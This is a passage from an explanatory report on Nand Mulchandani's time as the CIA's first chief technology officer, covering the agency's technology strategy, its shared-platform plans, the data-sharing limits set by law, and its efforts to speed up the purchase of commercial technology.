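# Nand Mulchandani as the CIA's first chief technology officer and the agency's technology strategy

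## Why the CIA created the post and whom it chose

Nand Mulchandani, an American technology executive, served as the first agency-wide chief technology officer (CTO) of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from June 2022 to June 2025. William Burns, the CIA's director, created the post in 2021 as part of a reorganisation that gave priority to China and technology. He chose Mulchandani, who had founded software companies in Silicon Valley and then helped run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), at the time the military's central office for adopting AI. The CTO was to advise on technology and set a strategy for the whole agency. Other officials ran the agency's computer systems, data and AI office, so the CTO had less direct control than the title suggests.

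### Burns's reorganisation

At his confirmation hearing, Burns promised an "intensified focus" on competition with Beijing. He took over the CIA in early 2021 and that spring ordered reviews of China, technology, people and partnerships. On 7 October the CIA (2021) announced the resulting changes. A China Mission Center would bring together the agency's work on the Chinese government, and a Transnational and Technology Mission Center would cover emerging technologies, economic security, climate change and global health. Burns also created the CTO post and a fellowship that would bring technical experts into the agency for a year or two. *Martijn Rasser on CIA and Emerging Technology* (Patja, Priess and Rasser, 2021) also lists a new corporate board devoted to technology issues.

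A CIA mission centre brings together officers from different branches, such as analysts and the operations officers who recruit spies, to work on one region or subject. The agency had about a dozen, according to CBS News' *CIA creates new mission centers focused on China and technology*. Burns folded the centres for Iran and North Korea back into regional ones, which left China as the only country with its own centre.

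Rivalry with China was one reason for the emphasis on technology. In March 2022 Burns told the Senate Intelligence Committee that nothing would matter more to the CIA's future than its ability to compete technologically, and he described technology as the main arena of competition with China, according to The Record's *CIA announces first-ever chief technology officer*. The other reason was that cameras, biometric checks and mobile phones had made it much harder for a spy to meet a source unobserved, a condition CIA officers call ubiquitous technical surveillance. David Cohen, the deputy director, said in September 2021 that the agency could not "roll back the clock 30 years" and had to learn to operate in secret under such surveillance.

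Michael Morell, a former deputy director, told CBS News that technology was a bigger area for growth than China, partly because the agency had "a long way to go". He thought the CIA had to understand foreign technology, use new technology in its own operations and analysis, and protect itself from what its adversaries were using. The new mission centre did much of the work of understanding foreign technology. Sheetal Patel, who led the centre, says in *Expert Q&A* that it studied the companies and supply chains around an emerging technology, and how that technology could affect national security, so that a rival's advance would not surprise the government. The CTO's post was more about bringing good technology into the agency for its own use.

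### The Meyerriecks review

Soon after Burns arrived, he asked Dawn Meyerriecks to review the CIA's technology efforts. From 2014 to 2021, she had led the Directorate of Science and Technology, which develops much of the agency's technical equipment. Her review called for something of a culture change, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story. Meyerriecks said the CIA had long believed it could do everything itself, but now had to accept that commercial companies had already developed some of the technology it needed and had designed it to keep information secure. She saw no reason why the agency could not "adopt and adapt commercial technology".

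This was a frank judgement from someone who had run one of the agency's technology branches for seven years, but taken literally it goes too far. The CIA had long bought from and invested in the technology industry. About 25 years ago it helped to found In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit venture capital fund that backs young companies whose products intelligence agencies could use. In-Q-Tel's investments helped to expand the data analytics company Palantir and the firm whose product became Google Earth. The agency had also adopted Amazon's cloud computing years before Burns arrived. Meyerriecks was describing a habit of mind that had persisted despite these exceptions.

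In-Q-Tel could not change that habit alone. The agency also wanted offers from established firms and from startups with other investors, and those companies faced secret requirements and slow contracting. By January 2025, the New York Times was describing Mulchandani's mandate almost entirely as making it easier for private companies to sell to the CIA.

### What was new about the "first" CTO

On 29 April the CIA (2022) announced Mulchandani's appointment and said he would ensure that the agency was using the latest innovations and looking ahead to the next ones. Mulchandani added that he would help to build "a comprehensive technology strategy" with industry and other partners. According to The Record, he would lead that strategy and report directly to Burns. He took up the post on 21 June 2022. He gave his first interview as CTO to the CIA's podcast, *The Langley Files*, in March 2023,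 and the hosts said that the strategy was complete.

The agency called Mulchandani its "first-ever Chief Technology Officer," but Gus Hunt, a career CIA officer, had used the title from 2009 until he retired in 2013. Governing's *Gus "Ira" Hunt* credits him with setting the direction of the agency's information technology, speeding up the adoption of new tools and leading the move to Amazon's cloud. Hunt was CTO for the chief information officer, who ran the agency's computer systems, while Mulchandani answered to the director. In Stanford GSB's *Nand Mulchandani* (2024), an interview with the university's business school, Mulchandani said the idea was to elevate the position and make it part of the senior leadership team.

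The new CTO post differed from the old one in rank and reach, but it did not necessarily carry more power over particular systems. Hunt, the earlier CTO, worked inside the office that ran the agency's computers and led one very large project there. Mulchandani ranked much higher but was not publicly known to run a comparable system.

### Why Mulchandani

Mulchandani had spent more than two decades in Silicon Valley, mostly in security software and infrastructure software for large organisations. He made his name there with four startups that larger companies bought: Oblix (bought by Oracle), Determina (VMware), OpenDNS (Cisco) and ScaleXtreme (Citrix). The CIA's notice of his appointment credited him with co-founding all four, but he told the agency's podcast that he had joined OpenDNS as chief executive. Stanford GSB's profile also describes him as co-founder of three companies and manager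 of a fourth. The discrepancy is small, since he had experience running startups either way, but other biographies have repeated the CIA's version.

After his last company, Mulchandani took a degree at Stanford and another at Harvard's Kennedy School. He was thinking of running for Congress, but the seat he wanted never opened up. A Harvard classmate put him in touch with Jack Shanahan, an Air Force general who was setting up the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) and wanted a technologist as his partner. Mulchandani had never been inside the Pentagon. He worked at the JAIC from 2019 to 2022 as its CTO and, for a time, its acting director. He later described the experience as a case study in changing a very large organisation.

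Mulchandani's experience in both business and government explains the choice better than any single technical skill. He told Stanford GSB that the CIA wanted a "dual-citizen" of Silicon Valley and government. As a founder, he had sold software to big organisations and knew what a supplier needs from a customer. Three years at the Pentagon had shown him why government customers so often fail to provide it. He had not made his career in intelligence. He said he had never visited the agency before he met Burns, and that Burns phoned with a job offer about ten minutes after their conversation.

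Mulchandani, an outsider, said on the podcast that spying traditionally depends on small, targeted operations that leave little trace, whereas a software company succeeds by reaching scale. He wanted to bring the software company's way of working into an agency built around small operations.

### Who was responsible for what

Most of the agency's digital work belonged to the Directorate of Digital Innovation, one of the CIA's five main branches, created in 2015. Jennifer Ewbank, a former operations officer, took charge of it in 2019. In SpyCast's *Digital Innovation and the Next Frontier of Intelligence* (2024), an interview she gave after retiring, she says she ran the agency's computer systems and secure communications, cybersecurity, data policy, AI, open-source intelligence, cyber collection and digital training. In February the CIA (2024) announced that Juliane Gallina, a former chief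 information officer of the agency, would succeed her. In July 2026 SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) reported that the directorate had become the Directorate of Mission Systems.

The directorate had a separate AI office, which opened in January 2021, more than a year before Mulchandani arrived. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief artificial intelligence officer, explained the office's work alongside Gallina in a March 2024 episode of the CIA's *The Langley Files*. She led an AI strategy that covered tracking how adversaries use AI, applying AI to the CIA's own work, and evaluating and governing the tools the agency adopts. Raman said she worked for Gallina and that Ewbank had selected her.

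| Office | Head | Main responsibilities | Answered to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief technology officer | Mulchandani, June 2022 to June 2025 | Technology strategy for the whole agency, links with industry, watching emerging technology | The director |
| Directorate of Digital Innovation | Ewbank from 2019, Gallina from February 2024 | Computer systems, cybersecurity, data, AI, open-source intelligence, cyber operations | The director and deputy director |
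| AI office, within the directorate | Raman | AI strategy, its implementation and governance | The head of the directorate |

The CIA therefore had a technology strategy under Mulchandani and an AI strategy under Raman, and neither official has publicly explained how the two fitted together. Authority over existing systems is clearer. The chief information officer, the chief information security officer and the chief data officer all worked under Ewbank, who told SpyCast that they had agency-wide authority. That suggests binding decisions about the CIA's networks, security or data normally came from one of them. Mulchandani could propose a direction and argue for it with Burns.

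He described his function on the podcast as "an all Agency technology play", by which he meant bringing people from different directorates and mission centres together. This is an ambitious task at the CIA, where officers practise compartmentation, sharing information only with people who have a specific need and the authority to see it. If one officer's files leak or an adversary recruits him, the damage is limited to what he knew. The practice helps protect the lives of the agency's sources, some of whom foreign governments have caught and executed, and Ewbank said that officers who have lived through such a loss become still more committed to it. One drawback is that people in different parts of the building may not know that they are working on the same technical problem.

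The only well-documented case of Mulchandani exercising direct authority is the renovation of his offices. The agency gave him small, dark rooms on the seventh floor, near its top leadership, with closet-like rooms for reading the most secret material. He had most of the old offices replaced with movable desks and open meeting areas, where he hosted speakers and informal discussions for staff from across the agency. The space gave him a way to get colleagues talking, since he could not simply instruct them. He told the CIA's podcast that the arrangement unsettled some people.

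Some descriptions of the job imply more control. Mulchandani told Stanford GSB that a big part of the job was "managing a very broad portfolio of tech". Fortune (2024), introducing an Associated Press interview, said he "oversees" projects including a generative AI application used by thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies. The application drew on open-source data, which the article defines as unclassified information that is public or commercially available.

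However, Ewbank was responsible for open-source intelligence. Her directorate had inherited a worldwide staff who monitored and translated foreign broadcasts and newspapers and sent the results to Washington. As online material became too much for any staff the agency could hire, the directorate automated more of the collection, translation and summarising. Ewbank describes Osiris, the CIA's generative AI tool, as part of that effort. "Oversees" probably meant that Mulchandani helped guide such projects and spoke for them in public. Neither he nor Ewbank said that he had formal control of Osiris.

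The exact limits of his authority are unclear. In the podcast and the Stanford interview, he mentions no budget of his own, no power to sign contracts and no right to overrule a directorate that preferred a different system. He may still have had some of these powers, since an intelligence agency has little reason to publish its internal rules. The technology board that Burns announced in 2021 may have settled disagreements between the directorates, but its powers and the CTO's place on it are also unclear. Most likely, Mulchandani could shape the strategy and take his case straight to the director, while the people who ran the systems decided much of what the agency built or bought.

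According to his announcement, reported by MeriTalk, Mulchandani left the CIA on 21 June 2025, exactly three years after he started, and was returning to the private sector. The Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, made him a visiting fellow for 2025–26. He also stayed on as an adviser to the CIA, so he was still working with the agency when he made his later remarks about it.

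## Shared platforms and the study of emerging technology

Burns and his deputy, David Cohen, wanted Mulchandani to make two large changes, which he described in Fast Company's *The CIA’s CTO and deputy director explain the future of spying*, an interview he and Cohen gave at the South by Southwest festival in Austin in March 2023. One was a "one CIA" approach, in which small technology projects from across the agency would form a common platform. The other was to look further ahead at outside technology and ask what fields such as biotechnology, AI, space and fusion would be like in two and five years.

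The CIA does not appear to have published the text of its technology strategy, so outsiders know it mainly from interviews. ODNI's public *Vision for the IC Information Environment* (2024) is a technology roadmap for all the US intelligence agencies, which ODNI coordinates. *Software-Defined Warfare* (Mulchandani and Shanahan, 2022) is the fullest design published under Mulchandani's own name, and it sets out how the US military should build its computer systems. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, released the paper on 7 September 2022, when he was already at the CIA. It is not a plan for the agency, but it explains the engineering case for shared platforms in more detail than his interviews do.

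### Why separate projects repeat the same costs

A platform here means a set of common services, such as cleaned data, computing power and standard connections, on which different teams build their own applications. If twenty teams each want an AI tool that needs the same ten archives, and every team works alone, the agency may have to build and repair 200 connections. A platform reduces that number to thirty, because each team and each archive connects to it once.

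Each team working alone also has to clean the data, for instance by reconciling different spellings of a name or removing duplicate records. Mulchandani and Shanahan expected much of the saving to come from doing this work once, so that a programmer could write only the new part. They thought this would lead to many small applications that nobody builds now because preparing the data costs too much.

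Computing has a similar problem, because a team that buys its own machine needs enough capacity for its busiest day, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time. In the paper's example, a mainframe costing millions of dollars might run at 10 percent of capacity. Teams that share a pool of smaller machines can use more capacity when they need it and release it afterwards.

Maintenance may be the most persistent burden, since AI software needs retraining as conditions change. A system that learned to recognise objects in the muddy or snowy fields of Eastern Europe may do badly over the open water of the South China Sea. Someone has to gather new data, then retrain, test and re-release the model. A platform can provide common tools for this work, but each model still needs suitable data and people who can judge its results.

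The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an account of a talk by the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis. Some of these projects may have overlapped, but the figure does not show how much work the teams duplicated, since some of them may already have shared data and computing. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, warned in GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says* that AI adoption could become fragmented and inefficient without leadership like hers. She wanted AI to be available all the time so that officers could build it into their everyday work.

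### Scale against secrecy

Mulchandani told Fast Company that scale ran "counter to the spying mission, which is small and secret". A software company spends heavily to write a program but can then serve each extra customer for very little, so its cost per customer falls as it grows. Spying becomes more dangerous as it expands, because each extra person who knows about an operation could reveal it, and each reuse of a method gives a foreign security service another chance to notice the pattern.

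The conflict is milder for some of the agency's work. Thousands of officers can safely use the same tool to translate foreign newspapers, but it would be riskier for them to share a device for contacting one source in a hostile capital.

Even for routine work, a common platform concentrates risk. An intruder or disloyal officer who gets into one isolated project sees only that project, but on a shared system they might reach many. A fault can also stop everyone's work at once. Mulchandani and Shanahan warned the Pentagon about such "single points of failure" and compared them to an aircraft carrier, whose loss would leave the ships around it with little purpose. They proposed spreading work across many interchangeable machines and having engineers deliberately break parts of the system to see whether the rest kept running, as Netflix did with a tool called Chaos Monkey. These measures protect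 well against breakdown but much less against theft. Copying secret data onto more machines may even give an intruder more places to look.

A platform can also leave the agency dependent on whichever company supplies it. The paper calls this the "Roach Motel" problem, in which the customer's data goes into a system and cannot get out. It proposes that the government own the interfaces, the standard connections through which programs exchange data, and let any supplier use them for free. A competitor could then replace one application without rebuilding everything beneath it.

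Old systems make this harder. At the paper's launch, Shanahan said AI added to existing weapons systems had worked, but not nearly as well as it could have if engineers had designed it in from the start, according to Defense One's *DOD Must Put Software at the Core of Its Operations, Report Says* (2022). The paper concedes that most organisations that have succeeded with its methods were digital from the beginning. It therefore recommends dividing the problem into independent parts and connecting them to a common core over time.

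In June 2026, a year after Mulchandani left, CIA director John Ratcliffe announced a "data sprint" to make the agency's data easier to find and use, and promised to standardise data across the agency. His speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (CIA, 2026), suggests that the "one CIA" approach had not yet produced common data standards.

### Data that the law keeps apart

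In a May 2024 interview with the Associated Press, carried by SecurityWeek as *Insider Q&A*, Mulchandani said he met little cultural resistance to generative AI inside the agency. He said the difficulties were compartmentation and the way the agency had built its systems. In many cases, he said, "the separation of data is not for security but legal reasons".

If the agency separates two databases only for security, it can weigh the risk of a leak against the value of joining them, and stronger protection may reduce the risk enough to justify joining them. Any legal limits on who can use the information, for what purpose or for how long apply however safely the agency stores it.

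He did not name the laws he had in mind, but the CIA's rules on information about Americans are a plausible example. The CIA director and the Attorney General approve these rules under Executive Order 12333, which governs US intelligence work. According to the CIA's *Statement on the Release of the Central Intelligence Agency’s Updated Executive Order*, the rules limit access to electronic communications that the agency has not yet evaluated and require training for the people who handle them. With few exceptions, the agency must destroy such communications within five years. Engineers who put this material on a shared platform would have to enforce those limits there too. If they trained an AI model on it, deleting the original communications would not delete what the model had learned from them.

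Governments can also change the limits. ProPublica reported in February 2026 that the Trump administration was loosening decades-old controls on sharing law enforcement information with the CIA and other intelligence agencies. Some officials said this could break rules against gathering information on Americans inside the United States, while the administration said it was lawful. Such disputes matter more when agencies share platforms, because a change in access rules can open a large body of records to many more people at once.

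Mulchandani told the AP that new technologies might help to combine data while preserving encryption and privacy controls. He did not say which ones. Several known methods fit that description:

- **Federated learning** trains one model on data in several places. Each office trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model, which a central computer combines.
- **Secure multi-party computation** lets several offices calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Suppose three offices want to know how many reports they hold in total on a company. An office with seven reports splits that number into random-looking parts, such as 45, −60 and 22, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. The other two offices do the same with their own counts. Each office adds up the parts it holds, and the three sums together give the total.
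- **Homomorphic encryption** allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data. Only someone with the key can read the answer.
- **Confidential computing** decrypts data inside a protected part of a processor, where the operator of the machine should not be able to see it.

A related form of multi-party computation could let two offices find out which phone numbers appear on both their lists while keeping the rest hidden. All of these methods have drawbacks. Calculating with encrypted data can be very slow, and the changes to a model can reveal something about the records behind them. The methods are also much better at counting and matching than at giving an analyst the full document she needs to read. A lawyer still has to decide whether calculating with a restricted file counts as using it.

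Combining the data may be difficult even where the law allows it. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) wrote about the future of spycraft in *Emergent Intelligence*, drawing on experience in the CIA's digital directorate. They said their ideas relied heavily on substantial advances in AI's ability to process and combine large, varied datasets.

### Technology as a subject of intelligence

The second change was in what the CIA studies. Mulchandani told Fast Company that the agency had long made two-year and five-year assessments of global security, but that doing so for technology was "a brand-new thing for us". This was an exaggeration, since the CIA was assessing Soviet work on artificial intelligence as early as 1964, including a program that learned to judge the seriousness of burns, according to *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the agency's journal. Cohen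 was more careful, saying that the CIA had historically concentrated on military weapons and now had to treat technology more broadly as an area of competition and conflict.

It was Cohen who named six fields on which the agency was concentrating:

- wireless communications, including 5G and 6G
- microelectronics, especially semiconductors
- biotechnology and bioengineering
- advanced computing, especially quantum computing
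- financial technology
- advanced power

Cohen said the agency had to consider how an adversary might use each technology against the United States and how the CIA might use it in its own work. He did not list AI separately, although he thought it would soon help the agency process open-source material. The CIA's website now lists roughly the same six technologies, plus AI and space.

Much of the information on these subjects is public, and Cohen mentioned scientific papers, conferences and journalism. He still thought that progress in these fields had not reduced the need for human sources, because the agency wanted to recruit people who could explain how far its adversaries had got and how they might use their advances. A published paper on a new chip, for example, is unlikely to mention that a foreign army has ordered it.

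Mulchandani met people because, he said, technology is an industry of founders and the agency needed "a feel for the street". He had just met two founders in Austin who had an AI idea and were still looking for their first investment. A company at that stage may have no product or sales, so conversation is one of the few ways to learn about it. His meetings were open contacts with people who might build something useful, unlike the secret recruitment Cohen had in mind.

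Officers also have to recognise valuable information when they hear it. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer now at the RAND Corporation, doubts that most of his successors would notice a passing reference to extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process for making advanced chips. He recommends basic AI training for every case officer and would leave deeper technical questions to specialists at headquarters.

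### Surveillance as a reason to change methods

The same technologies endanger the officers who collect this information. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Report on the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts* (2025) defines ubiquitous technical surveillance as the widespread collection and analysis of data to connect people with things, events or places. Besides camera footage, this data includes call logs, phone locations and payment records, which can place two people together even if nobody followed either of them. HSToday's *Sinaloa Hack of FBI Phone Part of 'Existential' Tech Surveillance Threat* quotes the inspector general's report as saying that such exposure had affected FBI operations and threatened the safety of its sources.

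Following a trained officer used to take several teams, with vehicles and long hours of waiting, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. Mulligan explains how AI reduces the work involved, since software can search months of recordings for a familiar face or an odd change of route. If an officer leaves a package and a source collects it a week later, investigators may be able to go back through the recordings and connect the two, exposing the source even if nobody noticed the officer at the time.

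Mulligan expects officers to adapt, partly by using old methods more carefully. He imagines a memory card glued inside a paper cup, which the officer has to toss away as litter because setting it down carefully would look unnatural. Concealing who is an officer becomes more important, because a security service can investigate every cup dropped by a known spy but not every cup dropped in a city. These are his recommendations, and he makes few claims about what the CIA does today.

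Patel, who led the CIA's technology mission centre, has said that such surveillance makes human intelligence more complicated but not impossible. Mulchandani wanted to "turn the tables" and use the new technology to the agency's advantage. In January 2025, for example, Burns said that tools developed by the CIA were helping spies move through cities where authoritarian governments watch people with AI-powered cameras.

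AI can help an officer choose a meeting place or plan a route to detect followers, but Mulligan points out that a foreign service can use similar tools to predict those choices. If many officers follow one system's advice, they may start to behave alike. Mulligan wants officers to use the tools and then apply their own "idiosyncratic" judgement. A shared platform could supply the maps and data for this work, but letting it standardise officers' decisions would be risky.

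### The office as an attempt at culture change

Mulchandani thought new systems would achieve little unless the agency changed its habits. In Metis Strategy's *The CIA's CTO Nand Mulchandani on AI, National Security* (2024), he said the CIA's culture had kept it from engaging with the technology industry as deeply as it needed to. He meant his renovated office to demonstrate the kind of change he wanted.

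Mulchandani expected the open space to create "a culture of talking" and to show visiting entrepreneurs that the agency was ready to change. It could also help the platform plan by revealing duplicated projects. But he admitted on the CIA's podcast that only a limited number of people in a large organisation could pass through one office. An open floor also does not change the rules of compartmentation. The New York Times, in a story that The Star reprinted, called it an open question whether the cultural changes would last.

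## Buying commercial technology and working with startups

A company that wants to sell software to the CIA must learn what the agency needs, win a contract, obtain security clearances and show that its product is safe to run on secret networks. John Ratcliffe said in his June 2026 speech, which the CIA published, that this often took three years or more before 2025. Mulchandani wanted to shorten the process by cutting rules and telling companies more about the agency's problems.

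### What a company has to go through

The CIA keeps many of its needs secret, so a new company may not know that it has something the agency wants. The CIA's *Competition Requirements* (2017), a release of procurement rules from 2004 to 2008, gives part of the reason. The agency's procurement chief had decided that publicising all its contracts, including unclassified ones, could expose sources and methods. Contracting officers instead invited bids from as many suppliers as they thought practicable. They were supposed to consider companies without clearances too, but an unknown startup still depended on an officer finding it. Other federal agencies often reserve contracts for small businesses, but the CIA refused to do so. It may have changed these rules since.

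Companies can now approach the CIA first. The agency runs an unclassified website where suppliers can register and look for opportunities, and a contact form for anyone with an innovative product. The agency promises to reply within 45 days, but only if it is interested. The industry events it lists are for companies that already have clearance.

Juliane Gallina, who led the Directorate of Digital Innovation, set up a team called Digital Futures to help new vendors find the right part of the agency. The team introduced more than 350 of them in 2024, according to GovConWire's report of a talk she gave, *CIA's DDI Pursuing Better Relationship With GovCons* (2025). At a pitch day for AI products, 103 companies submitted 203 ideas, and the directorate chose 46 of the companies to present. These figures don't show how many companies won contracts.

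Under the older rules, a purchase without competition needed a written justification, and larger purchases needed approval from more senior officials. The agency's lawyers also reviewed the justification if the purchase was worth at least $3 million, or $5 million for commercial products. This could be awkward for startups, because a company selling a new kind of product may have no competitors. The higher limit for commercial products suggests that the agency was already making them slightly easier to buy by 2008.

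Agencies use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most federal procurement rules, mainly for research and prototypes. The Pentagon had used such agreements for decades, but Gallina said the CIA signed its first only in the autumn of 2024, more than two years after Mulchandani arrived. Her directorate had awarded five by April 2025. Each took months, and she wanted future ones to go "much, much" faster.

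Clearance is a problem throughout classified contracting. A company generally needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it before it can handle secrets, and it may then need vetted staff and a secure place to work. A startup can get stuck because it needs clearance to read the detailed requirement but may need a customer before anyone will sponsor it. Even with a sponsor, it may spend months paying engineers who cannot yet do the work. The CIA does not appear to have published how long it takes to clear a new supplier.

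Federal rules also require the product to pass a security assessment before an official authorises it to run on government systems. Ratcliffe said that buying technology for the whole CIA had taken as long as 24 months on average, and that the assessment then took at least nine more. A startup's product can change a great deal in that time, so officers may receive a version that its other customers have already stopped using.

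Even an authorised product may not reach many users. Compartmentation can keep one office from learning that another has already tested it, and Ratcliffe admitted that the CIA had not coordinated its approaches to individual companies very well. A company might have to explain itself several times to different parts of the agency.

### The six-foot chart

In January 2025 Mulchandani unrolled a six-foot chart for the New York Times. It showed the approvals and other steps a company needed to get a contract with the agency. Officials had added each rule for a reason, such as a problem with an earlier contract or project, but together the rules had made it hard for companies to work with the government.

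The chart showed the whole sequence of steps. A two-week step looks harmless on its own, but twenty in a row take about nine months. Officials also have little reason to remove a step, because colleagues will blame them if the old problem returns, while nobody in particular is held responsible for the delay the step causes.

The CIA was reviewing the rules and trying to cut some of them, which the Times expected to take years. The safest to cut are probably those that duplicate another check or guard against something that can no longer happen. A rule against favouring one supplier would be riskier to cut, because the temptation to do so remains.

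To address the secrecy problem, Gallina said, the agency had declassified some material to "expose a little bit" of what it was trying to solve, so that technology firms could compete for the work. For example, it might ask for software that transcribes noisy recordings offline, but not disclose who is speaking or where an officer made the recording. This works best for needs that many organisations share, because a request for a very unusual device could reveal to a foreign security service what the CIA is planning or cannot yet do.

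Mulchandani also wanted to talk to investors. All Global News' *CIA's First CTO Nand Mulchandani and the Trump Transition*, a reworded version of an interview he gave after the November 2024 election, reports that the agency was starting a programme to brief investors and startups on its challenges and strategic aims. A venture capitalist who knows what the agency will need in five years can back a company that has no suitable product yet, whereas news of a single contract helps only companies that already have one. But the briefings could favour investors whom officials already know, and founders without those connections would hear about the agency's needs later or not at all.

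In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed venture fund, could not solve this by itself. It can give a young company money and introduce it to people in the agency, but the company still needs a contract, clearances and a security assessment. In-Q-Tel also does little for a large company that doesn't need its money.

### The case for buying

An agency that buys a finished product shares the cost of developing it with the supplier's other customers, and can test the product before committing. If it builds its own version, it pays the full cost, including every later update, and may end up with something worse than what its officers use at home.

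The CIA had accepted much of this argument before Mulchandani arrived. Doug Wolfe, then its chief information officer, told a Silicon Valley audience that many of the solutions the agency needed were "similar to the private sector" (Fortune, 2015). Mulchandani told Metis Strategy that one big change he was working on was how the agency would "lean into, integrate, and talk to the tech industry".

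Some officials speak of "commercial-first thinking", which goes further than what Mulchandani told Metis Strategy. Colonel Timothy Trimailo of the US Space Force used the phrase at a 2026 intelligence summit, according to GovCIO Media's *IC Agencies ‘Operate in the Gray’ to Accelerate Acquisition*. The approach suits some of the CIA's needs much better than others, because companies compete to sell databases but few have a reason to develop a hidden transmitter.

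In January 2024 Mulchandani discussed AI and government at a Washington summit run by the venture capital firm a16z, which released the recording as *Intelligence in the Age of AI with new CTO of the CIA* (Mulchandani, Casado and Harris, 2024). Martin Casado, one of the hosts, is a partner at a16z, which has a fund for companies that work on national interests such as defence. Those companies would gain if agencies bought more from startups. This does not make Mulchandani's case for buying from them wrong, but it gives Casado little reason to press him on the drawbacks.

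### Dependence, security and old safeguards

Buying commercial technology can give a supplier power over its customer. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, said that earlier commercial AI contracts had created a "vendor-lock crisis" that put active military operations at risk, according to a16z's description of an interview with him, *Emil Michael* (2026). These included contracts with Anthropic, whose models were in sensitive Pentagon systems under terms that restricted their use. Michael was speaking for one side of a dispute with the company. David Ulevitch, an a16z partner, also opposed Anthropic's position, according to Hoffman's *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind* (2026).

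Whether a supplier should limit how a government uses its product is a separate question from whether the government can cope with a disagreement. An agency that can switch suppliers may accept strict terms because it can leave if they become unworkable, but one that has built its daily work around a single product is in a much weaker position. The CIA's use of several AI suppliers reduces its dependence on any one of them, as would the government-owned interfaces that Mulchandani and Shanahan had proposed for the Pentagon.

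In June 2026, Amazon offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, available until October 2030, for moving computing work to its cloud. Amazon told FedScoop that the CIA planned to use the offer (*CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*). The credits make it cheaper to move to Amazon's cloud but would not cover the cost of leaving it.

Security is harder to judge. A popular product has many users who may find and report its flaws, and a large company can afford good security engineers, but popularity also makes the product a better target. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in normal-looking updates from SolarWinds, a trusted supplier of network software, and used it to enter several US government departments. A startup may be an even easier target if it has few security staff, and it may also rely on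 code written by people it doesn't know.

The CIA's security assessment exists partly to find such problems, so speeding it up could weaken it. But the assessment could remain as thorough if the agency mainly cuts waiting time and repeated paperwork. Justin Doubleday, a reporter at Federal News Network, said on The Federal Drive's *CIA emphasizes speed under new acquisition framework* (2026) that it "remains to be seen" whether the CIA can balance speed and security.

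Buying faster also does not ensure that the agency chooses the right product. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *The Intelligence Community's Acquisition Revolution* blames slow and opaque contracting for driving startups away, but says agencies must "buy smarter" as well as faster. It expects them to want products that work with their existing systems. Such products are hard for a startup to build if it has never seen those systems.

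### Ratcliffe's changes

Ratcliffe agreed with the diagnosis before he took office, telling the Senate at his confirmation hearing that the CIA had "struggled to keep pace" as innovation moved to the private sector. Ratcliffe (2025), in *Ratcliffe Opening Statement*, also praised the new CTO post as an effort to make the agency's technology more cohesive and to "build bridges" with outside technologists, but said much more remained to be done.

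On 9 February the CIA (2026) announced a new framework for buying technology that included central vetting of vendors and a simpler process for authorising software. Doubleday explained that central vetting lets offices share the results of one check on a company's security and performance, which could spare the company from repeating it. The agency also promised to use its "unique authorities" to bring in prototypes quickly but did not say which authorities it meant.

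Efstathia Fragogiannis was in charge of the changes. She had come from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in November 2025 to run procurement. The deputy director, Michael Ellis, declared the CIA "open for business" to both startups and industry leaders, according to Washington Technology's *CIA announces new acquisition framework to speed tech adoption* (2026).

Ratcliffe reported the first results on 30 June in a speech at an Amazon conference. He said the agency had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months, a number that would previously have taken several years, and was moving towards its goal of completing most acquisitions within six months. It had reduced bureaucracy and let officials at lower levels make more decisions. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships would give companies a single point of access. Gallina's old directorate, now the Directorate of Mission Systems, had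 lost its open-source and offensive cyber work so it could concentrate on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure.

Fragogiannis later told the intelligence summit that the average acquisition time had already fallen from between two and three years to six months, partly because the agency had cut the number of reviews.

This would be a very large improvement, but the figures are hard to compare. Ratcliffe's old average was for technology bought for the whole agency, and he did not say how many of the 400 acquisitions were agency-wide. Small purchases usually go faster, so a different mix could lower the average even if large ones took as long as before. The CIA had also announced the framework less than five months before his speech, so any purchase both started and finished under it by then must have been quick, and slower ones would not yet have been counted.

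It is also unclear whether the six-month target includes the security assessment. The framework aims to shorten the whole period from defining a need to authorising the product, but Ratcliffe's target was for "acquisitions", and he had listed the assessment as a separate stage. If a nine-month assessment still followed a six-month purchase, officers would wait 15 months instead of six, though that would be less than half the old three years.

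### How much of this was Mulchandani's doing

The 2026 changes continue what Mulchandani was trying to do, and the single office for companies fits his wish for closer contact with industry. There is much less evidence that he caused the changes. A year before he arrived, Margaret Augustine, then the CIA's procurement executive, already planned to expand the agency's "industry base", according to INSA's *Innovative Changes Enhancing CIA Acquisition* (2021). She had also reduced the classification of some work during the pandemic so that people could do it outside the office. Gallina's directorate then set up Digital Futures and signed the first "other transaction" agreement.

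The White House was also pushing for more commercial buying. An April 2025 executive order, described in MITRE's *Acquiring Commercial Solutions*, told the Pentagon to prioritize commercial products and faster contracting. Another order that month called for more commercial buying across the federal government. To enforce it, OMB's *Increasing the Acquisition of Commercial Products and Services* (2026) told agencies to report the number and value of their recent non-commercial contracts. The CIA may not have had to file such a report, but a director appointed by President Trump had good reason to follow the policy anyway.

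Mulchandani may have helped persuade the agency's leaders that the old process was failing, and he stayed on as an adviser after he left. But the CIA announced the framework more than seven months after his departure. In his June speech, Ratcliffe credited the framework and the new procurement executive for the faster buying and did not mention Mulchandani.

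## Generative AI in the work of intelligence analysts

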